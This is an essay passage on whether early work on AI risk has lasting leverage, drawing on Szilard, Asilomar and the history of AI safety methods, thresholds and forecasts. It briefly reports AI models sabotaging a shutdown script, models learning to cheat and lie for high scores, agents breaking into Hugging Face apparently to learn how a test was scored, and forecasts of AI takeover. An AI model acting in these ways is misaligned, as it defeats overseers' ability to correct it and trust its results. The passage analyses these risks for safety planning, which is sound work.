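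Garfinkel said that an action has leverage if it influences something that could go either way, the result lasts, and people can tell beforehand whether it will be good or bad. A technology can be extremely important without giving anyone this leverage. His example was an Englishman in 1780 who wanted to make industrialisation go well for the world of today. Even if the man had known how much industry would matter, it isn't clear that he could have done much.

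When Lempel and colleagues asked what such a person might have tried, Garfinkel suggested helping a better country to lead, spreading inventions faster or speeding up growth, but he wasn't convinced by any of these. Britain became dominant by industrialising first, but its position had faded considerably 200 years later, and perhaps no individual or organisation could have changed who led. The shift to farming would have been even harder to steer. It seems to have brought more hierarchy, slavery and disease, but so slowly that people probably didn't notice.

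### The argument from industrialisation

To reach a pessimistic conclusion about AI, the comparison needs three premises:

1. AI will resemble industrialisation in the ways that matter for leverage.
2. Around 1780, nobody faced a choice whose effects would still shape the world today.
3. If somebody did face one, they couldn't have known which option was better.

Either of the other two premises, combined with the first, makes leverage over AI look unlikely. Garfinkel drew a weaker conclusion from the comparison, that importance doesn't imply leverage, and he still favoured work on AI.

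The comparison also sets a very high standard, because the Englishman has to improve a world more than two centuries away. Someone in 1780 who wanted fewer deaths in the factories of 1800 had a much easier task, and most preventive work on AI is closer to that second task.

The first premise is doubtful if AI could kill everyone. Extinction would be permanent even with no institution to preserve it, and we can know it would be bad without predicting the values of the year 2250. The Englishman had no comparable disaster to prevent. This difference gives people today leverage only if the danger is real and they can reduce it now, so it helps to look at people who foresaw a particular danger from a new technology and acted.

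### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists six features that might make AI safety work unlikely to succeed: the danger is new, few leading scientists worry about it, predicting it takes complicated reasoning, the remedies have few other uses, there are few chances to learn from mistakes, and people start work at least fifteen years ahead of the danger. The group looked for past efforts with these features and listed four. One is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs. The other three involve Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had read the novel.

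In 1933 Szilard realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the chain reaction would release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon, and in 1936 the British Admiralty agreed to keep the patent secret. Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military in it, and it isn't clear which of these Szilard wanted.

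Szilard was too early to know what he was dealing with, because nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible. He planned to start his experiments with iridium. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that there was no good reason in 1934 to think the idea workable. Circumstances also changed. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, suggests that owning the patent might have given Britain some influence if events had moved slowly, but patent law was irrelevant in a world war. Sceptics of acting early predict this kind of failure, in which a measure designed for one set of circumstances works badly in later ones.

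Szilard's early thinking became more useful after German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He had also predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. The historian Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard and his friends revived much the same plan in early 1939. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

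Several American and British physicists agreed to cooperate. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but reluctantly accepted a delay. The plan failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team was one of only two groups then doing the crucial experiment. The team disliked secrecy on principle, feared losing credit and funding to rivals, and doubted that everyone would keep quiet. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting the pact. Fermi had written to the French team in February without mentioning secrecy.

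In April 1939 French physicists published the number of neutrons that fission released, which was high enough for a chain reaction. MIRI says this caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Germany held a secret meeting on fission a week after the publication.

Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or another leading physicist had proposed it, so they might have accepted it. Even then, it would probably not have caused much delay. According to Ord, once news of fission was out, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week.

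Szilard had more success afterwards. He persuaded Fermi not to publish evidence that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite's properties inaccurately, and they came to depend on heavy water, a scarce alternative whose production the Allies could sabotage. Publication might not have helped them, since they seem to have overlooked accurate Soviet measurements in a prominent journal. In May 1940 Szilard also got the physicist Louis Turner to withhold a paper on how to make what we now call plutonium. The Germans understood plutonium's potential for a bomb by July, so the delay can't have held them back for long.

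MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

People disagree more about the 1939 letter in which Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was built. The letter led to a small committee, whose chairman later filed away a British report that a bomb was feasible. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and helped to persuade the Americans to start a full programme. On either account, a few individuals had a large influence, but this was within a few years of the bomb, when its basic physics was already known.

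### The failure to prevent an arms race

Some of the same scientists correctly foresaw an arms race after the war. Niels Bohr wanted America and Britain to bring in the Soviet Union as a partner before the bomb was finished, which he hoped would prevent one. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill dismissed the plan. In 1945 Szilard petitioned the American government to give Japan an informed chance to surrender, and to consider the danger of an arms race, before using the bomb, but he failed too. In September Vannevar Bush, who had pushed the bomb programme into production, warned President Truman against a secret race and argued for international control. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

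Bohr's plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets he wanted to share. Nobody can know whether it would have worked. Bohr understood the danger, had a proposal and could speak to both leaders, but he couldn't get them to adopt it. This suggests that forecasting may not be the main obstacle to early action.

Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had considerable foresight and some notable successes, but were "not obviously creating good effects overall". Many had joined the project to stop Hitler from being the only person with a bomb, which Ord considers reasonable given what they knew. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

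### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Cobb (2025) says in *Money and murder* that the participants were excited by the technology but terrified of accidentally creating diseases.

The concern began with an experiment in 1972, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but decided against it after another scientist objected. In July 1974 a committee he chaired called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, and everyone complied, including those who disagreed. The conference ended the pause and recommended safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, made a condition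 of its grants.

In his interview, Garfinkel tentatively offered genetic engineering as a case of people usefully discussing a risk decades early, though he said he didn't know the case well. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the genetic engineering risks discussed there were immediate, because the experiments were already feasible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled little discussion of dangers five or more years away, and Grace found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead. Asilomar shows that scientists can respond quickly to an immediate danger, which if anything supports people who would rather wait.

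It is also hard to credit with preventing harm, because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. The caution was still defensible, since a small chance of a disastrous epidemic can justify a pause. The clearest benefit was a side effect of the guidelines, which forced many researchers from other fields to learn to handle microbes safely. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* also credits the conference with shaping biosafety levels, the system for classifying how risky an experiment is. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) thinks the conference's real legacy is the idea that scientists should regulate themselves, rather than any specific rule.

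Nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms that escape from laboratories about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions would remove half the harm if each escape gave people a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape destroyed civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. The weakened bacteria that scientists developed for safer experiments also turned out to be hardier than the scientists had believed.

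Several conditions that helped at Asilomar apply less to AI. The field was small, and the scientists who led the effort were among its most respected members. They feared that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves, and a law professor frightened them on the last night with a talk about legal liability. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, because competition and commercial pressure are greater.

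### The American Constitution

The delegates who wrote the American Constitution met in 1787, seven years after Garfinkel's imaginary Englishman was wondering what to do. Garfinkel accepts that their decisions have lasted for centuries and influenced the political systems of other countries. So at least some people around 1780 did make choices with lasting effects. But the delegates weren't trying to steer industrialisation, and they had the rare opportunity to set up a new government.

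They also achieved some of what they intended. Garfinkel guesses that they would be horrified by how powerful the presidency has become, but pleased that the separation of powers survives. This suggests that people can sometimes foresee the value of a general structure even when they can't foresee the railways, factories and weapons it will have to govern.

Garfinkel doubts that such cases are common, or that they last long enough to matter to someone thinking in terms of thousands of years. Ancient Egypt was a dominant power for millennia, but little of its culture shapes the world now. Major religions are probably the best examples of lock-in. Confucianism has influenced China for more than two thousand years, but the world has changed so much that it's hard to say what would count as the outcome Confucius wanted. Garfinkel still guesses that some aspects of Chinese society are closer to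 what Confucius hoped for than they would have been without Confucianism.

According to Wellerstein, Szilard's campaign led physicists to set up their first serious system for security review of papers. Civilian officials and then the army took over this secrecy between 1939 and 1943. The people who built it thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent. Szilard's most durable influence on nuclear technology was therefore unplanned. This is evidence that early choices can persist, but not that the people making them can foresee their results.

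### How far to trust these examples

MIRI studied Szilard because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. It gave a similar reason for studying Asilomar in a second *New report* (2015). Both were therefore candidates for the most successful early action so far, and both look weaker on close inspection. Grace adds that the main actions around Asilomar met their immediate goals, but that this is partly a selection effect, because people picked those actions out as important afterwards.

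Suppose a hundred people try to reduce a distant danger and five succeed. If historians remember four of the successes but only about five of the failures, their readers will think that early action works nearly half the time, when the true rate is one in twenty.

Retelling also makes the remembered cases look better than they were. Wellerstein calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and says Szilard's patent looks visionary only if one ignores the parts that were wrong or confused. Popular accounts tend to do this because a lone genius makes a better story than a committee. Ord warns of a similar bias in his own list of influential people, which favours those whose actions were easy to observe or happened to have large effects.

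There may be a smaller bias in the other direction, since people may conclude that there was never any danger if early action prevents a disaster completely. But this doesn't seem to explain Asilomar, because scientists later did much of the research under much looser rules, and it proved fairly safe.

AI Impacts asked whether efforts like Szilard's are rare because few people attempt them or because they usually fail. Only frequent failure would be a reason for pessimism. AI Impacts' four examples are too narrow to answer the question, because all of them concern nuclear weapons and three involve the same man. They do give some reason to doubt detailed plans that people make before they understand the technology.

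### Why AI might offer more leverage

A handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so persuading a few people could change most of the systems that matter. The Englishman of 1780 would have had to influence thousands of manufacturers. Oliphant's effect on the atomic bomb project suggests that individuals can greatly influence a project run by a few groups. But an agreement among a few groups can also be fragile, since Joliot-Curie's team alone defeated Szilard's plan.

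Even if development is concentrated, the leader may not have time to add safety at the end. Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British bomb programmes leaked to the Soviet Union within about two months to two years, despite wartime security. If AI secrets leak as fast, a company that leaves safety until just before it builds general AI will have rivals close behind and almost no time for safety work. He concludes that people must work on safety while they develop the technology. He acknowledges that the Soviet spy network may have been unusually good, but his argument holds if there is even one capable rival.

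AI developers may also make choices that carry over into many later systems. Garfinkel mentions training methods, minimum safety standards and ways of testing, though he admits he is vague about how they would persist. He compares this to Microsoft Windows, which kept certain features and security flaws for decades. The effect could be stronger in AI if each generation of systems helps to build the next. Chan and colleagues fear that an early flaw might then spread without anyone choosing to keep it. But developers can replace a method within a year if they find a better one, so early choices have a lasting influence only if developers keep copying them.

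The most ambitious argument is that AI could make lock-in much more durable. Governments depend on officials and citizens who die, change their minds or refuse to obey. If people eventually hand economic and political decisions to software, they may build their values and institutions into code and stop taking an active part. Garfinkel thinks such arrangements could be much more stable than traditional institutions. If so, the past decline of states and ideologies would be a poor guide to how long these arrangements would last.

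He is much less sure that this gives anyone leverage now. If the handover is gradual or far off, the decisions that last may be ones people make at the end, after revising or abandoning today's. In 2018 he thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon, even with rapid progress. Nobody has since shown which present choices would last, so possible lock-in seems a weaker reason to act early than the small number of developers does.

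Garfinkel acknowledges that while few people are thinking about a problem, each of them can have more influence, and they may be able to frame it before it becomes politicised. But they still have to judge what would be good in a world they can't picture. That is a serious objection to fixing a detailed set of values or institutions in advance, but a much weaker one to preventing a few people, or a faulty system, from permanently choosing these for everyone else.

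## How safety measures go out of date as the world changes

Premise 5 of the sceptical argument is that measures designed for today's world will fit a later one badly. Szilard's patent was an early example, and there are now examples in AI safety. Developers may start building AI in a new way, the number that a rule relies on may stop being a good measure of danger, or the government or company behind a measure may change its policy. All of this has happened since 2015, yet some safety methods from that period are still in daily use. How much the failures matter depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

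### When developers build AI differently

In 2018, the machine-learning researcher Jon Gauthier came back from an AI safety workshop doubting an assumption behind much of the work. Researchers were studying safety problems in small, artificial settings and expected their solutions to help with far more powerful systems later. Gauthier pointed out that this works only if engineers still build AI in roughly the same way by then. He called the possible change in methods a "paradigmatic gap", using "paradigm" to mean only the tools and procedures engineers use, rather than a whole scientific world view.

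His point weakens a common reply to sceptics who ask why anyone should work on superintelligence when it is decades away. Safety researchers reply that solutions may take decades to find, but starting early doesn't help much if the early work is on the wrong kind of machine.

Gauthier gave the example of horses in New York. The city had over a hundred thousand working horses in the 1890s, and flies that bred in their manure helped to spread typhoid. A planner could have limited the number of horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or found better ways to remove the waste. Electric trams and then cars replaced the horses, and manure stopped being a problem. Collisions with pedestrians remained one, but traffic lights and airbags have little in common with whatever protected people from runaway horses. Safety work on AI could fail by solving a problem that later disappears, or by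 solving a lasting problem only for systems that are later replaced.

A paradigmatic gap mainly threatens measures that do no good until some future danger arrives. Sweeping the streets in the 1890s was useful whatever came later, because the waste was making people ill at the time.

Gauthier also listed features of machine learning that he thought might change, though he admitted that any such list would look silly in hindsight. They included training a system and then releasing it, learning by many small adjustments to a network's numbers, and giving systems separate, well-defined tasks. He expected most of them to be obsolete within decades. Eight years later, developers still train neural networks by small adjustments and then release them, and they rely on reinforcement learning more than they did in 2018. The biggest change, which he hadn't listed, was that developers stopped building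 a new agent for each game or task and began adapting a single large language model to all of them. The basic methods have been more stable than Gauthier feared, but this change was hard to foresee, and the decades he had in mind aren't over.

Laws can also go out of date as technology changes. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, but a language model has no single intended use. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the act in 2024.

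### Idealised agents and human feedback

Two lines of alignment research from the 2010s show how differently early work can turn out.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) studied idealised agents, which are mathematical descriptions of a perfect decision-maker rather than working programs. It asked how to give such an agent a goal without also giving it a reason to interfere with its off switch. If the agent gets 10 points for finishing a job and none for shutting down when told to, it will disable the switch. If shutting down is worth 20 points, it will press the switch itself. If the designers adjust the points so that the agent is indifferent between finishing and shutting down, it has no reason to keep the switch working. The paper did not find a satisfactory solution.

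Developers don't build language models by assigning points to outcomes, so this mathematics has had little direct use. But the problem itself has reappeared in language models. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some of them sabotaged a script meant to shut them down.

The other line of work was learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. A separate program, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. If it gives clips A and B the scores *R*_A and *R*_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

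1 ÷ (1 + e^(*R*_B − *R*_A))

When two clips have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. When one clip leads by two points, it predicts an 88% chance that they will choose that clip. If people's choices differ from the predictions, the reward model adjusts its scores. Meanwhile, the system practises behaviour that earns high scores, and people compare new clips of that behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

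The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and old video games, the kind of small artificial setting Gauthier was worried about. But the method requires only outputs that a person can compare, so it also worked on text. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a language model it had trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe human feedback as a key technique that made ChatGPT possible.

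Gauthier expected nearly the reverse. He accepted that the most philosophical parts of safety research would carry over to a new paradigm, but doubted that practical work would. So far the practical method has done better. Two commenters on his argument suggested that safety work might itself bring about a new paradigm, and he replied that much of this work could just as well be called better machine learning. Human feedback supports both points, since it helped create the current generation of AI products and companies adopted it largely because it improved them.

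It is too early to dismiss the theory, because we would see its value mainly if present methods failed. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan for that case.

A safety method can also stay in use without working. Christiano, who co-invented training on human feedback, now argues that developers' training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Christiano and Wiblin say that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A method that depends on people's judgement also gets weaker as AI does more work that people can't check.

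The tests that safety researchers built in those years have mostly gone out of use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) offered a set of simple grid puzzles as minimal checks for learning agents. One tested whether an agent behaved differently when its supervisor was absent, and another tested whether it would collect reward in a way its designers hadn't intended. Companies now test language-model agents on realistic computer networks instead. The problems those puzzles tested for have persisted. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored.

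### When a number stops tracking danger

Lawmakers can't easily define dangerous AI, so they regulate models by how much computation was used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

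When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model trained with just under the threshold in late 2026 can do roughly what would have taken 27 times as much computing in late 2023. Better chips and higher spending also multiply the available computing power by about 3.75 a year, or 53 in three years, which would put the largest models at around 10²⁷ operations.

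Because of these trends, a regulator who wants to cover every model above a certain level of ability has to lower the training threshold each year, while one who wants to cover only the few largest models has to raise it. A training threshold also doesn't count the computation that reasoning models do while answering, which gives them some of their ability.

A computing threshold is easy to apply, and a company knows before training a model whether the model will cross it. The European Commission may amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This flexibility makes the EU's threshold more likely to stay useful than one that only a new law could change.

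Test suites have gone out of date even faster. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to fix, as a more reliable version of an older test. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the test was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a very high score might partly reflect remembered answers. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore fail about a sixth of the test.

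METR's suite had a different problem, which was that the best models became too good for it. An outgrown test can still show that a model has reached some level of capability, but it can't show that the model is safely below a higher one, which is the result a company needs if it wants reassurance before a release.

A measurement can become inaccurate when people change how they work. METR had been running experiments that compared how long software developers took to do tasks with and without AI. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR explains that it is changing the design, partly because many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once. If a developer used to finish one task in an hour and now has four agents finish four tasks in the same hour, each task still takes an hour. A study that times single tasks would find no gain, although the developer finished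 four times as much.

Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research has kept its meaning better, because it depends on whether AI helps the company make two years of progress in one, rather than on a particular test or amount of computing. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold marks the point by which the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

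The drawback is that almost nobody can tell when the company has crossed the threshold. Even after investigating inside Anthropic, METR could only place the true acceleration within a wide range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already met the threshold, as thezvi recounts. The company had denied this in August. A rule about consequences goes out of date slowly, but it is harder to check than a rule about computing power, because it requires investigators with good access instead of just arithmetic.

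### When institutions change

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was signed. To prepare for technical change, the order had directed the Commerce Department to update the reporting threshold regularly, but it ended because of a change of president, not an outdated threshold. Reports on the largest models would have been about as useful in February 2025 as in December 2024.

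The order still fitted the world well enough, but the new president didn't want it. Premise 5 describes a different failure, in which measures no longer fit the world. If measures fail mainly because new leaders don't want them, better forecasts of AI would do little to make them last, and broader political support would do more.

Part of the American effort outlasted the order. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano was its head of safety from 2024 to 2026, under both presidents. Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it was still testing new models in September 2026. Both governments changed their priorities but kept an organisation with staff who could test AI.

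European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amending law moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review reported that this law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin. The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

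A delay of 12 to 16 months does little harm if the danger is twenty years away, but if the danger is two years away, the delay uses up most of the time in which the rule could have helped.

Company policies are easier to change than laws. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a rewritten policy had dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The risk that the pledge addressed remained, but competition had made the pledge harder to keep, and Anthropic was free to withdraw it.

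But the new policy also committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports. METR reviewed one of them and concluded that the company had understated how much its research was speeding up. And in August 2026 Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks without the old pledge in place. The pledge would have mattered most for a long pause that made the company fall behind its competitors, a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

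Outside scrutiny of companies is similarly insecure. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), groups like METR get access at the companies' discretion while state laws and other rules on auditing slowly take shape. Anthropic has announced that it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. METR disclosed that one co-author of its report on Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. Under METR's updated policy, that person would now have to withdraw from the work. A company that disliked an auditor's findings could end this kind of access much more easily than a bank could get rid of its government examiners.

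### What the lasting measures have in common

Learning from human feedback, the EU's adjustable threshold and the national testing institutes don't depend much on how an AI system works inside. People can compare two answers whatever produced them, and an institute can test whatever companies build next. By contrast, the corrigibility mathematics assumed a particular kind of agent, and the grid puzzles assumed a particular kind of training.

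People could also revise each of these measures without starting again. Researchers adapted human feedback from robots to text, and governments gave their institutes new names and priorities. But the executive order shows that a procedure for updates isn't enough when the person in charge wants to get rid of the measure altogether. A measure is more likely to last if people have a reason to keep it besides worry about AI. Companies would want human feedback even if no one cared about safety, and a government that cares mostly about national security still wants to know what AI can do.

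Companies will keep a safety method that improves their products, but the measures that matter most in an emergency, such as a pause, disadvantage the people who have to carry them out, so those measures may be less likely to last. There are also few cases to learn from, none much more than ten years old, and anyone looking for durable measures in 2026 will find those that happened to suit language models.

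### How quickly usefulness might fade

Premise 5 can be nearly true or nearly false depending on how long a measure has to wait. Suppose its usefulness halves every *h* years. After *t* years, the share that remains is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a half-life of four years, 71% remains after two years and less than 2% after 24 years. The table also shows a shorter and a longer half-life.

| Years until dangerous systems arrive | Half-life of 2 years | Half-life of 4 years | Half-life of 10 years |
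|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 84% | 93% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 76% |
| 13 | 1% | 11% | 41% |
| 24 | 0.02% | 1.6% | 19% |

These figures, including the four years, are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the half-life of safety measures. Real measures also don't lose effectiveness smoothly. The executive order remained fully in force until it lost all its force in a single day, and human feedback became more useful over its first five years.

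The half-life may also depend on the speed of AI progress. If research goes twice as fast, a technical measure's half-life may fall from four years to two, so that 50% remains after two years instead of 71%. This doesn't apply to laws, because faster AI research doesn't make elections come sooner. Today's measures would therefore hold up somewhat less well under early arrival than the four-year column suggests, but still much better than after a wait of twenty-four years.

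### Forecasts of when such systems arrive

In November 2026, according to thezvi, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, had moved his median date for the AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed influenced the group most.

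AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a good deal. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By spring 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought his median forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

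Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) finds that only one of the people it tracks moved his forecast earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. It adds that careful forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move next. Anyone who had planned closely around one of these dates would have had to redo the plan within a year.

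Christiano has become much more worried too. When he made his bet with Yudkowsky in 2022, he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. In his November 2026 lectures, as Christiano and Wiblin present them, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He stressed that this was a subjective judgement and that the number could not be derived from any model or set of past cases. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he saw a "reasonable chance" that within a year people would build AI much better than humans at almost everything.

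The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives a much later date. The median expert thought AGI would arrive in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The forecasters' median was 2047.

People often quote these dates without their conditions. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived would be in the late 2050s, if medians can be combined this way. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates are also for when most of the panel will agree that such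 a system exists, which could be some time after it does. AI could be dangerous long before then, for example if it were excellent at hacking but still too poor at legal work to meet the definition.

The survey closed in May, so the experts hadn't seen METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their forecasts were probably somewhat too cautious even then. The median forecast was that METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

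New evidence in November pointed the other way. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the fast forecasts imply. He writes that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He thinks these forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks, and that real research is messier. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive within a year, but only a weak reason to expect it in 2050 rather than 2032.

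Someone who thinks 2050 is the most likely date might still give an early date a fair chance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous systems arrive in two years and an 80% chance that they arrive in twenty-four. A measure with a half-life of four years would then keep about 15% of its usefulness on average, roughly ten times as much as if the later date were certain. More than nine-tenths of that average comes from the early date. The sceptical conclusion therefore requires confidence that dangerous systems won't come early, not just a late median, and the forecasts don't justify that confidence.

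thezvi warns against both mistakes. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, in his view, but so is one that has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

### Which radical change comes first

Even if advanced AI arrives late, its dangers might be the right thing to work on if nothing else transforms the world sooner. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris makes this condition explicit in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020). He calls something a "big deal" if it would be foolish to make concrete plans with steps that come after it. For example, if he knew that aliens would invade in a year, nearly all his five-year plans would be bad. He thinks AGI is a big deal in this sense, but so are nuclear war, powerful genetic engineering of humans, and whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer).

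It follows that people should work on whichever radical change comes first. If brain emulation were twenty years away and AI five hundred, Shlegeris would see no point in AI safety work, because a world full of emulated minds would invalidate every assumption behind it. In an online discussion, he said he would probably not work on AI safety if he thought AGI had less than a 30% chance of arriving within fifty years. He accepts premises 4 and 5 but still works on AI safety because he thinks AGI could arrive within fifty years and before any other change that large.

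Another participant in the same discussion was surprised that Shlegeris expected so much radical change from sources other than AI. They could think of only two other technologies that might transform the world within a century, bioengineering and nanotechnology, and expected both to develop slowly without AI's help. If that is right, Shlegeris's condition is easier to meet, because few other technologies could transform the world before AI does.

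A stronger reply is that AI itself may transform the world before it becomes dangerous. In Garfinkel's gradual scenario, systems too weak to threaten anyone's control could do much of the work in science, offices and government before dangerous systems exist. That would be a big deal by Shlegeris's definition, so his own rule would count against concrete plans for the dangers that come after it.

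High prices could create such a gap even after AI matches people's abilities. Shlegeris points out that a system as capable as a person would hardly change the world at $500,000 an hour. At $100 an hour, about what a trained professional costs, things would get interesting, and at $10 they would be "really, really wild". If the price started at $10,000 an hour and halved every 18 months, it would reach $100 in about ten years and $10 in about fifteen, and institutions could change a great deal in that time. But Shlegeris guessed that AI would go from far too expensive to very cheap in only a couple of years, or even less.

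The reply is a good objection to detailed plans for a distant superintelligence, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. The first big change would still be AI, so by Shlegeris's rule people should work on that. Some of this work would remain useful later. A government that had learned to inspect AI companies while their systems were weak would find it easier to inspect them later, even if it had to replace every test it used.

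How much the world changes between the arrival of useful AI and dangerous AI depends on the length of the gap. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could take over AI research and then all office work within a year or so. Research methods might be unrecognisable by the end of that year, but most laws, courts and ministries would be the ones that exist now. If the gap is closer to twenty years, people will have had time to rebuild those institutions around AI, and a detailed rule from 2026 would probably fit them very badly.

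## Which preventive work to do now and which to leave until later

The five premises of the sceptical argument, even if all true, don't show that acting now achieves little. Even if AI improves gradually, its dangers show up first in weak systems, and measures designed today fit the later world badly, some early work can stay useful. Someone who learns to test AI systems in 2026 can learn new tests in 2036, so their training doesn't go out of date the way a detailed rule does.

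The conclusion also depends on three unstated assumptions: that early work would consist mostly of measures fitted to today's world, that people would lose nothing by starting later, and that dangerous systems would not arrive until today's measures had stopped working. Forecasts differ too much for anyone to rely on dangerous systems arriving that late. The other two assumptions are true of only some kinds of work.

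### When an hour of work is worth most

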